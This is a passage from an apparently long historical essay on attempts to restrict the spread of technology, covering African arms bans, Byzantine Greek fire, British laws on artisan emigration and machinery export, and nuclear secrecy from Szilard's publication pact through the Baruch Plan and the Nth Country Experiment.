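*Ways of the World with Sources*, a university textbook, reports that Menelik also bought weapons from Russia, France, Germany and Britain. All four had signed the Act. Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia* attributes Russian support to sympathy for another Orthodox Christian country, and French support to a wish to obstruct Italy. These sales show that a supplier agreement does little to restrain its members when they are rivals. Each power cared more about keeping rifles from Africans who might fight it than from those who might fight someone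 else.

Good used weapons were also cheap and plentiful, because European armies were replacing their single-shot rifles with magazine rifles. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives a rough figure of up to 100,000 breech-loaders for Menelik's stock in 1896, most of them single-shot models no more than 30 years old. When Italian supplies ended, Menelik increased his other imports, many of them through Harar, a city with trade links to the Red Sea.

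On March 1, 1896, Menelik's army destroyed an Italian force at Adwa, and in October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. The rifles helped, but the Ethiopians also greatly outnumbered the Italians, whose columns had lost contact with each other during a night march. Still, Menelik could hardly have won so completely with the flintlocks that the Act's signatories thought suitable for Africans.

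### Rifles before railways

Ethiopia won at Adwa with modern rifles but without a railway or any large industry. According to United Nations University's *Firearms in rural and traditional Ethiopia and human rights*, firearms had the longest sustained impact of all the European technologies brought into the country.

This order of adoption was common. In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, Hariri and Wingender assembled data on when countries around the world adopted new weapons, and found that non-Western countries have generally taken up new arms much faster than other new technology since at least 1850. In every region except Western Europe, most countries were further behind in economic development than in weapons.

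One reason for the difference, as the Chinese steel plants suggest, is that a factory needs trained staff, parts and supplies to stay useful, while a soldier can fire an imported rifle after fairly little instruction. Rulers also needed rifles more urgently than the wealth a railway could bring, because a king without rifles might lose his throne to a neighbour who had them.

Hariri and Wingender argue that early access to arms helped rulers entrench themselves before their societies had modernised enough to press for political reform. Countries whose weapons were further ahead of their development had less democracy, more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. Bad government might cause such a gap, so Hariri and Wingender used the timing of inventions and the way weapons spread between countries to isolate the effect of the arms. Ethiopia fits the argument less neatly, because regional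 lords also stockpiled rifles, which helped keep power divided.

The finding suggests that arms bans did not keep modern weapons out of most of the world, but it does not measure the bans' effect. It rests on a comparison of arms with other technology, not of countries under a ban with similar countries without one. Weapons could have spread faster than railways and still have arrived years later than they would have without restrictions.

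### The same muskets among four peoples

National data also give little detail on who had the guns and how they used them. Macola (2010), in *Reassessing the Significance of Firearms in Central Africa*, found that the role of guns varied from one people to the next in what is now north-western Zambia. Earlier historians had argued that guns mattered little in the region before colonial rule because the imported muskets were so poor. Macola objected that Central Africans had for generations insisted on guns as payment for slaves and ivory, which would be strange if the guns hardly worked.

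The Luvale had many muskets by the 1850s. They used the guns to hunt elephants and raid their neighbours, and owning one became part of being a man. In 1875 some Luvale hunters admired a British explorer's modern rifle but thought it too short, until he showed them what it could do.

An early Lozi ruler shut out the traders who brought guns from Angola, because they wanted slaves in return and he needed the labour at home. His successors bought guns but monopolised the trade, and King Sipopa only lent the guns to his subjects, so that he could recall them at any time. A Czech visitor, Emil Holub, estimated in 1875 that nearly 2,300 guns had entered the kingdom in recent years. About 2,000 were ordinary muskets, and only ten were breech-loaders.

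The Kaonde used muskets as money. The tsetse fly made it impossible to keep cattle in their country, so they made marriage, inheritance and compensation payments in guns and powder. The Ila, who kept cattle, acquired few guns and suffered repeated Lozi raids.

Macola relied heavily on European travellers, whose accounts were often prejudiced and whose figures were guesses. Even so, his evidence makes it hard to argue that muskets were useless or had the same effect everywhere. A ban on guns would have deprived a Luvale hunter of his livelihood, a Lozi king of a means of controlling his nobles, and the Kaonde of a form of money.

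### Where bans held

Africans bought guns more easily where several suppliers competed, as Native Americans had. Salisbury therefore thought a complete prohibition impracticable, since it would have to cover the whole continent. Britain and Germany each accused the other of letting arms into its colonies. Private individuals also undermined the rules. Europeans seeking concessions from the Lozi king Lewanika in 1889 and 1890 brought him modern rifles as presents.

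Control of the routes mattered as much as the law. The British South Africa Company, a private firm that governed the Lozi kingdom and the country around it, prohibited unlicensed imports of guns and powder in 1901. Traders from Portuguese Angola ignored the ban. The border was still disputed, so they could retreat into contested country where British patrols dared not follow. Officials also suspected that the Portuguese authorities were profiting from the trade. One company officer reported that every Kaonde man had a gun and many had two or three. After an arbitrator fixed the border in 1905, patrols became more effective, and by the early 1910s smuggling was in decline.

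By then people already had guns at home, and taking them away proved harder than keeping them out. The government required permits from 1923. After a year it had issued 600 in one district, where the official in charge was fairly sure there were more than 3,000 guns. In another district, officials began jailing owners of unregistered guns in 1924, so owners hid their guns and registration stopped altogether. A new official was more lenient the next year, and people registered another 669. The Cape Colony had done worse when it tried to disarm the Basotho in 1880. They fought back and kept their guns. But in North-Eastern Rhodesia, strict regulations from 1901 disarmed Africans almost completely, according to Macola. Guns had become common there only in the 1880s, which may have made disarming people easier.

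Guns also need ammunition, but some depend much less on outsiders than others. Central African smiths could repair the wrought iron of a musket, and its owner could make the flints and shot. A breech-loader needs cartridges from a factory. A ban on cartridges therefore affects rifles that people already own, much as the lack of American spare parts later grounded Iranian jets. The Brussels Act thus allowed muskets, which were the hardest guns to control after a sale, and banned breech-loaders, whose owners would have had to keep buying factory-made cartridges.

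Ethiopia still depended on imported ammunition after Adwa. In 1935, as Italy prepared to invade again, Britain and France stopped arms exports to both countries for several months. Italy made its own weapons, so the embargo hurt only Ethiopia, which had no coast and relied on routes through neighbouring colonies. Ethiopian troops ran short of ammunition, and Italy conquered the country in 1936. The Italian army also had aircraft and poison gas, and might well have won even without the embargo.

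## Secret recipes and bans on emigrating craftsmen

The Brussels Act was meant to keep finished weapons away from people who could not make them. Other holders of technology have tried to stop outsiders from learning how to make something, as the Roman emperors did with shipbuilding in 419. This required controlling the people who had the skill. The Byzantine (eastern Roman) Empire kept outsiders from learning to make a naval weapon for about five centuries. Britain tried to keep the skills of its textile workers and machine builders from outsiders, but gave up in stages between 1824 and 1843.

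### A weapon in several parts

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy fleets. In the 670s it helped to defeat the Arab fleets threatening Constantinople, the Byzantine capital. The chronicler Theophanes credited it to Kallinikos, an architect who fled to the empire from Syria after the Arab conquest, so the empire may have owed its most famous secret to a refugee. But Theophanes also mentions ships with spraying tubes shortly before Kallinikos arrived, and Charles et al. (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, suggest that he may only have improved an existing weapon.

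Scholars used to think Greek fire contained saltpetre, because witnesses described thunder and smoke, or quicklime, because water did not put it out. *‘Greek fire’ revisited* (Haldon, 2006) reports wide agreement that it was based on petroleum and had nothing to do with gunpowder or any other explosive. The Byzantines could collect crude oil near the Black Sea, and they probably thickened it with resin.

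*Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*, by Kokoszko and Leszka, describes how Greek fire probably worked. The crew heated the oil in a sealed container over a small brazier and raised the pressure with a pump, the siphon. They then opened a valve and lit the jet as it left a swivelling nozzle. The flame reached about 15 metres. In 2002 a team led by Haldon built a replica and fuelled it with a light crude oil from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian.

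A navy therefore needed the right oil, the recipe, the apparatus, suitable ships and a trained crew. The historian Alex Roland argued in 1992 that the Byzantines kept knowledge of these parts separate, so nobody who worked on one part understood the rest. An enemy who captured a crew could learn to fire the weapon but not to make more of the liquid. Roland largely inferred this separation from how complicated the weapon was and how little its captors managed to do with it.

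### Thirty-six captured siphons

In November 812 the Bulgarian ruler Krum took the Black Sea port of Mesembria and found 36 siphons for Greek fire, with a good supply of the liquid. The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov concluded that the Bulgarians had learned the secret. Kokoszko and Leszka think they probably had not. The siphons were built for ships, and the Bulgarians had no navy. They would not have known how hot to make the oil or when to open the valve. They could have identified the main ingredients by look and smell, but not the proportions. The port probably stored only ready-mixed liquid, and there is no evidence that anyone there knew how to make it.

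The captured equipment seems to have given the Bulgarians almost none of the weapon's effect. The best evidence is that no source mentions them using such a weapon for at least 174 years afterwards. Byzantine chroniclers wrote much of what survives about these wars, and they would probably have mentioned an enemy who used the Byzantines' own weapon against them. Even the fire-throwing devices that the Bulgarians eventually carried on a night raid against a Byzantine siege wall may have had nothing to do with Greek fire.

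The Arabs may have learned more. They captured a Byzantine fireship in 827, and some historians suspect that Euphemios, a Byzantine officer in Sicily, gave them the secret. A ninth-century Latin manuscript describes Arabs ("Saracens") heating a copper vessel of naphtha and other ingredients at the front of a ship and spraying the mixture through a bronze tube, which the writer compares to a toy squirt. Kokoszko and Leszka quote the passage as evidence of what Greek fire contained. If the writer was right that the men were Arabs, it is also evidence that an enemy had copied the weapon. Kokoszko and Leszka doubt that the Arabs ever used it nearly as well as the Byzantines.

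Modern ignorance of the recipe shows only that no written copy has survived. It doesn't prove, as they also argue, that the Byzantines kept the secret well. An Arab admiral in 850 may have known things about it that historians can no longer find out.

### The angel and the bribed governor

Much of the legend of liquid fire comes from *De administrando Imperio* (1985 edition), a manual of statecraft that the tenth-century emperor Constantine VII Porphyrogenitus wrote for his son. It explains how to refuse the foreigners who often asked for the weapon. The son was to tell them that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor, and had ordered that Christians make it only in their capital and never send it or teach it to another nation. A curse on the altar of the capital's great church threatened anyone who disobeyed, including an emperor.

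Constantine the Great died more than 300 years before Kallinikos arrived. The manual presents such speeches as "prudent and clever excuses", and it recommends the same story about an angel and a curse for foreigners who want imperial crowns and robes. The story is therefore good evidence of how the court refused requests but poor evidence of where the weapon came from. Claiming that God had forbidden the emperor to share the weapon was clever because it left no room to negotiate a price.

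The speech then describes a military governor who took large bribes from foreigners and gave them some of the fire. As he was about to enter a church, fire came down from heaven and consumed him. The emperor may have invented the governor as well as the miracle, but it would have been odd to tell foreigners that bribery had once worked if no such case was known.

Popular histories have added to the legend. Cartwright's *Greek Fire*, for example, attributes to Romanos II the declaration that crowns, princesses and Greek fire must never reach foreign hands, but his father gave him this advice. An eleventh-century chronicler wrote that the descendants of Kallinikos were still guarding the recipe in his day, but modern historians do not believe this.

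### How the weapon disappeared

Charles et al. date the use of Greek fire at sea from about 673 to at least the 1180s. When the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203, nobody reported seeing it. Either the Byzantines had forgotten part of the technique, or they had lost access to the oil as their empire shrank. Their navy had also declined badly by then.

Dividing a secret makes it harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose a weapon depends on four skills, each kept by a separate workshop, and a spy has a 30 percent chance of learning any one of them. His chance of learning all four is below 1 percent. But the knowledge of how to make the weapon is lost if even one workshop dies out without training successors. If each workshop has a 1 percent chance of dying out in any generation, the chance that all four last for 20 generations, or about 500 years, is 45 percent. The holder can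 reduce this risk by training more people or writing the method down, but each extra person or document gives spies another way to learn the secret.

Nobody knows whether Greek fire was lost in this way. It may have become less useful. It needed good weather and a target within 15 metres, and enemy captains had learned to keep their distance and to cover their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar. A government that no longer needed the weapon would have had little reason to pay anyone to practise the skills, and without practice they would soon have been forgotten.

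### Britain's laws against leaving

A Byzantine emperor was the only customer for Greek fire and could keep its makers in one city. British textile machines, by contrast, belonged to many competing firms, and thousands of people worked with them every day. Parliament could not keep such widespread skills secret, so it made it a crime to take them abroad. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery. The laws covered metalworking, clocks, glass, pottery and mining as well as textiles.

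In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith described Britain's penalties for enticing skilled workers to practise their trades abroad. A law of 1718 set a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A law of 1749 raised this to £500 for each worker and a year in prison, and doubled both for a second offence. A British diplomat could warn a worker who had already left to come home. A worker who did not return within six months forfeited his property in Britain, could no longer inherit any there, and became an alien. Smith thought such laws violated the "boasted liberty of the subject".

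Parliament passed separate laws on equipment. It restricted the export of knitting frames in 1695 and of tools for other textile trades between 1749 and 1782. Later laws covered equipment for working metal and for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. An Irish law of 1785 punished the export of certain textile tools with a £200 fine and forfeiture of the equipment. But Parliament twice made an exception for hand cards, the wire brushes that straighten fibres before spinning, to keep their makers in work.

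Customs officers had to enforce these laws at the ports. They could open crates, but they could not easily tell a spinner from a farm labourer, so they relied largely on passengers' sworn statements about themselves. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found few documented cases of artisans who lied under oath. One such artisan was Samuel Mearbeck, who emigrated to Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he answered with a joke from a satirical poem, that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

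Factory owners took their own precautions. Jeremy compares many of their mills to medieval castles, with high walls and a gatehouse. Workers also resisted teaching foreigners, because they expected it to lower their wages. But one Norfolk manufacturer let foreigners in, believing that a really complicated machine would discourage them from trying to copy it.

French recruiters got around the walls by approaching workers outside, probably at meal times or at the end of the day, and offering high wages. Once the workers were in France, their employers held on to them with contracts, debts and a passport system that the police helped run. Still, some employers sent workers back to England to get the latest machines and recruit more people.

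### The mule, the mill and the loom

In 1783 somebody sent a spinning mule from England to Philadelphia. Samuel Crompton had invented the mule a few years earlier, and it could spin much finer yarn than older machines. Joseph Hague, who had emigrated from Liverpool in 1774, tried to assemble it and failed, although he had already built the first spinning jenny known to have been made in the city. The jenny was an older and simpler machine. Jeremy concludes that when a technology was new to a country, the hardware was of little use without a mechanic who already knew it. Once people there had mastered it, they could learn later improvements from drawings or machines alone.

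A Philadelphia patent shows the same difficulty. In 1790 William Pollard applied to patent a version of Richard Arkwright's water frame, which draws cotton out between pairs of rollers before twisting it into yarn. Pollard included two later English improvements that made winding faster, but he still missed something basic. His drawing appears to show two pairs of rollers where Arkwright had used four, so his machine could not have drawn out the cotton nearly as well.

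Samuel Slater knew the water frame from years of work in a Derbyshire mill owned by one of Arkwright's partners. He decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded an immigrant machine builder and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. He sailed in 1789 without drawings or models. He went to Rhode Island instead of Pennsylvania because the merchant Moses Brown had bought spinning machines there that nobody could get to work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and by the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power.

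Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1810 and 1811 and memorised the design of the power loom. He was not a mechanic, but back in Massachusetts he worked with one, Paul Moody, and they had a loom running by 1814. Unlike Slater, who had practised the trade he brought to America, Lowell brought something closer to a design. A design was more useful in 1814 than it would have been in 1783, because America by then had experienced machine builders. Many of them were immigrants, such as the five Hodgson brothers from Lancashire, who signed a contract with a Delaware cotton-spinning firm in 1813.

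The Americans also quickly adopted British methods of control. In 1788 Pennsylvania passed a two-year ban on exporting manufacturing machines. The ban exempted wool and cotton cards, because Philadelphia made enough of them to supply the whole continent and wanted to keep selling them.

### Drawings, models or whole machines

In 1824 and 1825 two parliamentary committees considered whether to repeal the laws, and witnesses argued about what a foreigner needed to copy a British machine. The London engineers, led by Henry Maudslay, thought the French could work from drawings in an encyclopaedia. Textile manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk strongly disagreed. They thought even a model was not enough and that a perfect copy required a full-size "pattern machine". William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, testified that the French already had English machines but had "failed in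 setting them to work".

Jeremy attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in experience. The London engineers had built hardly any textile machinery. Maudslay had developed precision tools for cutting metal and probably overestimated what foreigners could do without such tools. Around Manchester more of the work was still done by hand, and the manufacturers knew how much of it was missing from drawings.

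Each side's opinion also suited its business. If drawings were enough, the export ban was useless and engineers might as well sell abroad, but if foreigners needed a whole machine, the ban was protecting the mills. Neither side was necessarily dishonest, but the committees had no neutral experts to ask. Hague's failure with the mule supports the manufacturers' view, though it suggests that even they overestimated how much a pattern machine would help a beginner. Maudslay's view became more accurate as foreign workshops acquired tools like his.

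### Machine makers against mill owners

Parliament repealed the ban on craftsmen emigrating in 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843, though the Board of Trade licensed some. For those 19 years, an English mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that his former employer could not legally send there. The Board also licensed exports of machine tools, so foreigners could buy British equipment to make the machines that Britain would not sell them.

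These contradictions came from a conflict between machine makers, who lost a sale whenever the government refused a licence, and mill owners, who feared that the same machines would produce cheap foreign cloth. The government tried to satisfy both. Jeremy judges that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it.

In the early 1830s, the mathematician Charles Babbage argued in *On the Exportation of Machinery* (republished 2023) that the export ban sacrificed machine makers "for the imagined benefit" of machine users. He thought the ban's supporters were too confident that they could keep knowledge in the country and underestimated how much machines would still improve. He expected a larger market to increase the number of machine makers, who might one day outnumber the users.

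In Krugman's model, described earlier, the leading region's relative wage depends on i/t, its rate of invention divided by the rate at which others learn to copy. The mill owners wanted to reduce t. Babbage's argument implies that the ban also reduced i, because it shrank the industry that did much of the inventing. If both fell by half, i/t would be unchanged and the leading region would gain nothing from the ban in the long run. Nobody measured either effect, so the model can't settle the argument, but it shows that slower copying alone was not enough to justify the policy.

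### Whether the laws bought time

The laws could have slowed the spread of machinery even though many people broke them. A mechanic who risked losing his inheritance by leaving might stay at home, and a recruiter who risked a year in prison would expect to be paid for the risk.

The dates in Jeremy's study of Philadelphia suggest that any such delay varied widely. James Hargreaves patented the jenny in England in 1770, and a Philadelphia magazine printed a drawing of an improved one in April 1775. A machine for preparing wool may have arrived in 1787, only a year after it appeared in England. But in 1796 a Scot patented a device that stopped a power loom when the shuttle jammed, and it turns up in Philadelphia only in 1814.

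The mule was even slower to catch on. In the 1820 census, taken 37 years after the first mule arrived, Jeremy could identify the type of 5,728 spindles in the region, and only 820 were on mules. By then the region had plenty of immigrant mechanics, so the British laws are unlikely to be the main reason. Jeremy attributes the timing to market forces, technical constraints, and the efforts of governments and others to help or hinder the transfer. American manufacturers mostly made coarser cloth and had less use for fine yarn.

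As with CoCom, there is no good comparison for judging the effect of the British laws. They applied to every foreign country at once, and for much of the period war also kept Britain and France apart. The laws probably bought some time in the early years, when a foreign town might have nobody who could assemble a mule and one emigrant mechanic could make a difference. Their effect must have faded as emigrants trained others. After 1824 the remaining ban also protected foreign machine makers from British competition. One of the largest was the Cockerill firm in Belgium, founded by a Lancashire mechanic's family.

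Events after the 1843 repeal partly support Babbage. British machine makers built up a large export trade, and Lancashire's cloth exports kept growing, with interruptions, until 1913. But the mill owners' fear eventually came true. Japanese companies equipped their early mills with spinning machines from Lancashire, and in the 1930s Japan overtook Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth.

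## Nuclear secrets and nuclear materials

Samuel Slater could reproduce cotton spinning in America from memory because Rhode Island already had wood, iron and running water, and could buy cotton. A spy who memorised every detail of an atomic bomb would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium for the explosive, and making enough of either takes large, expensive plants. A government that wants to keep the bomb from others can therefore hide knowledge, control material, or do both. Physicists were the first to try, and they could only hide knowledge.

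### A pact among physicists

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up sets off others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists suspected Szilard of wanting money from the patent and thought the reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

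In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

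On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, to say he might later send a cable proposing a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March the Paris group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going.

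The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. After German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on March 15, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi and had their journal hold back the group's papers. On March 31 their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr of Denmark went along despite his doubts.

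Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact against publishing. He and his colleagues disliked secrecy in principle and expected nuclear power stations long before nuclear bombs. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published while they kept quiet, they could lose the credit and perhaps their funding. An American press release had already mistakenly credited a Washington laboratory with their discovery.

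On April 22 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of a US government history, likewise says the secrecy effort collapsed when Joliot-Curie refused to join. The pact needed every capable laboratory to agree, so one refusal was enough to end it.

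A second attempt at secrecy was more successful because France had fallen and few American physicists still thought the danger remote. In early 1940 Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors. Fermi, at a senior colleague's request, reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in one. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June a revealing paper from Berkeley was published, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. He promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks his committee controlled everything published on fission in America, with no help from the government.

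Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany decided in late 1941 not to attempt a project on the American scale, according to Dennis, and a better reactor design might not have changed that decision. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

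### Compartments and spies

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, divided it into compartments so that people learned only what their jobs required. His security officers read mail and listened to telephone calls, but they caught no spies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). There were at least three, the most important being Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation. Compartments are little protection against someone whose job is central to the work, and in June 1945 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the laboratory tested the following month.

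Nuclear secrecy kept even American war planners from knowing how many atomic bombs their country had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a war plan of January 1946 that called for 196 bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven.

Secrecy also distorted forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb. Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union, working in complete secrecy, would probably need 15 to 20 years, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe found that secrecy rules stifled Bush and Conant's side of the argument, while the public trusted Groves because he presumably knew the most secrets. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years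 after the first American test.

Groves made another mistake with the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that he allowed the government to publish days after the bombing of Hiroshima. He wanted to justify the cost and to show staff exactly what they could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors, and Groves cut the passage from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions, noticed the cut, and inferred that the problem was important.

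Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union are fairly close together. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs, and the Nuclear Museum cites experts who put it at one to two years. Flerov, interviewed in old age for the book excerpted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), thought the spies had saved one or two years at most. He had a reason to give a low figure. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that the bomb was based on their information, and the offended scientists published secret records to show their own contribution. But even the scientists agreed that the spies had kept them from pursuing approaches that would have failed. The CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, knew nothing of Fuchs and predicted in 1946 that the first Soviet bomb might come between 1950 and 1953,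 which was a good forecast allowing for the time he saved.

Stolen design information probably saved the Soviet Union little time, because design was not the slowest part of the work. According to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*, the country had no significant uranium mining in June 1941 and had found no promising deposits. It later got ore from occupied Germany and from Czechoslovakia, but still had to build reactors and make plutonium. Soviet physicists could have worked out a good deal of the design while they waited for the plutonium.

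### Born secret

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission rather than the army in charge of nuclear work. Normally a document becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the Act made all information about making atomic weapons or their explosive material "restricted data" unless the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The Act also made the commission the owner of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country.

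Congress wrote the Act during an uproar over a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Zaidi and Dafoe cite surveys from September 1945 in which about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon build one anyway.

The Act cut off Britain, which had paused its own bomb programme during the war and sent its experts to join the American one. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to keep working together after the war, but hardly anyone in Congress knew this. The British government decided in early 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Without American help, Britain needed several more years and a great deal more money. The Act did not slow the Soviet Union, which already had Fuchs's documents.

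### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was debating the Act, the State Department asked a group of experts led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, how the world could control atomic energy. Their proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, focused mainly on material. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium supply and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among many countries so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. The experts wrongly believed that fuel could be treated to make it useless for bombs, so their plan let countries run their own power stations on fuel the authority had treated.

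Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's version returned mining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that each country punish its own violators. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Their abstention was widely understood as a veto.

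Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI, though they list many ways in which nuclear technology differs from it. They think the failure had more than enough causes. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Inspections were another obstacle, because any scheme open enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to a degree that Stalin considered dangerous. Stalin had in any case decided to build his own bomb, and many American officials saw no need to bargain away a monopoly they expected to last for years.

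If this is right, the plan would have failed even if it had been better drafted. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Still, secrecy seems to have made agreement less likely, because Groves's forecast of a long monopoly went largely unchallenged and made a deal look less valuable than it was.

### Three physicists and a magazine

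By the early 1960s Britain and France had the bomb too, and American officials wondered how hard it would be for the next country, the "Nth", to build one. The Livermore laboratory's Nth Country Experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the experiment.

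The physicists could use published sources and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid anything secret. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by looking surprised. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three years part-time and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test on paper. Under the born-secret rule, the physicists' design was secret as soon as they wrote it, and they were allowed to see it only because the laboratory had given them security clearances.

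The State Department described the result as a workable design. James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told the physicists that their bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that there was no evidence of success. The laboratory's reviewers, who had better computer programs, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and thought their confidence unwarranted, and censors had removed most of the evaluation. In a briefing released since then, Frank called the experiment a success, but the released records do not include the evidence for it. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

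The laboratory's cost estimates are less open to dispute. The design took about three person-years. The plants to make the plutonium would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, tested the born-secret rule when it planned to print an article in which Howard Morland tried to work out the secret of the hydrogen bomb from public information and interviews. The Department of Energy went to court, and a federal judge temporarily barred publication. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter that contained similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

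In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie judges that the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to Morland's article and seemed to confirm some of his guesses, since the government would hardly have sued over wrong ones. It also made collecting such information a cause for defenders of free speech. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. But a country has to be able to make an ordinary atomic bomb before it can make a hydrogen bomb, so no reader could have used the article to build one without a supply of plutonium or enriched uranium.

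### Whether the bomb could be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that published information matters less than it seems, because designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented, much as the Byzantines may have forgotten how to make Greek fire. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

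The early history of Los Alamos supports them. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi add, in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Britain, like the Soviet Union, took longer to copy the first American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. The American designers they interviewed insisted that computer programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

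The comparison with the Soviet Union and Britain is weaker than it looks, because both had to build plants for their material as well as learn to design a bomb. The Livermore laboratory is a cleaner case because American plants supplied its material. When it opened in 1952, it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two test bombs failed. But its designers were deliberately trying something new, which made failure more likely. Dennis also mentions China's gift of a bomb design and enriched uranium to Pakistan, which seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani bomb.

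Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Nobody has tested whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented through the loss of skill, since every country with a large arsenal still employs designers. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats that loss as only one part of lasting disarmament. A country would also have to dismantle its stocks of material and the institutions built around them.

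### How material controls work

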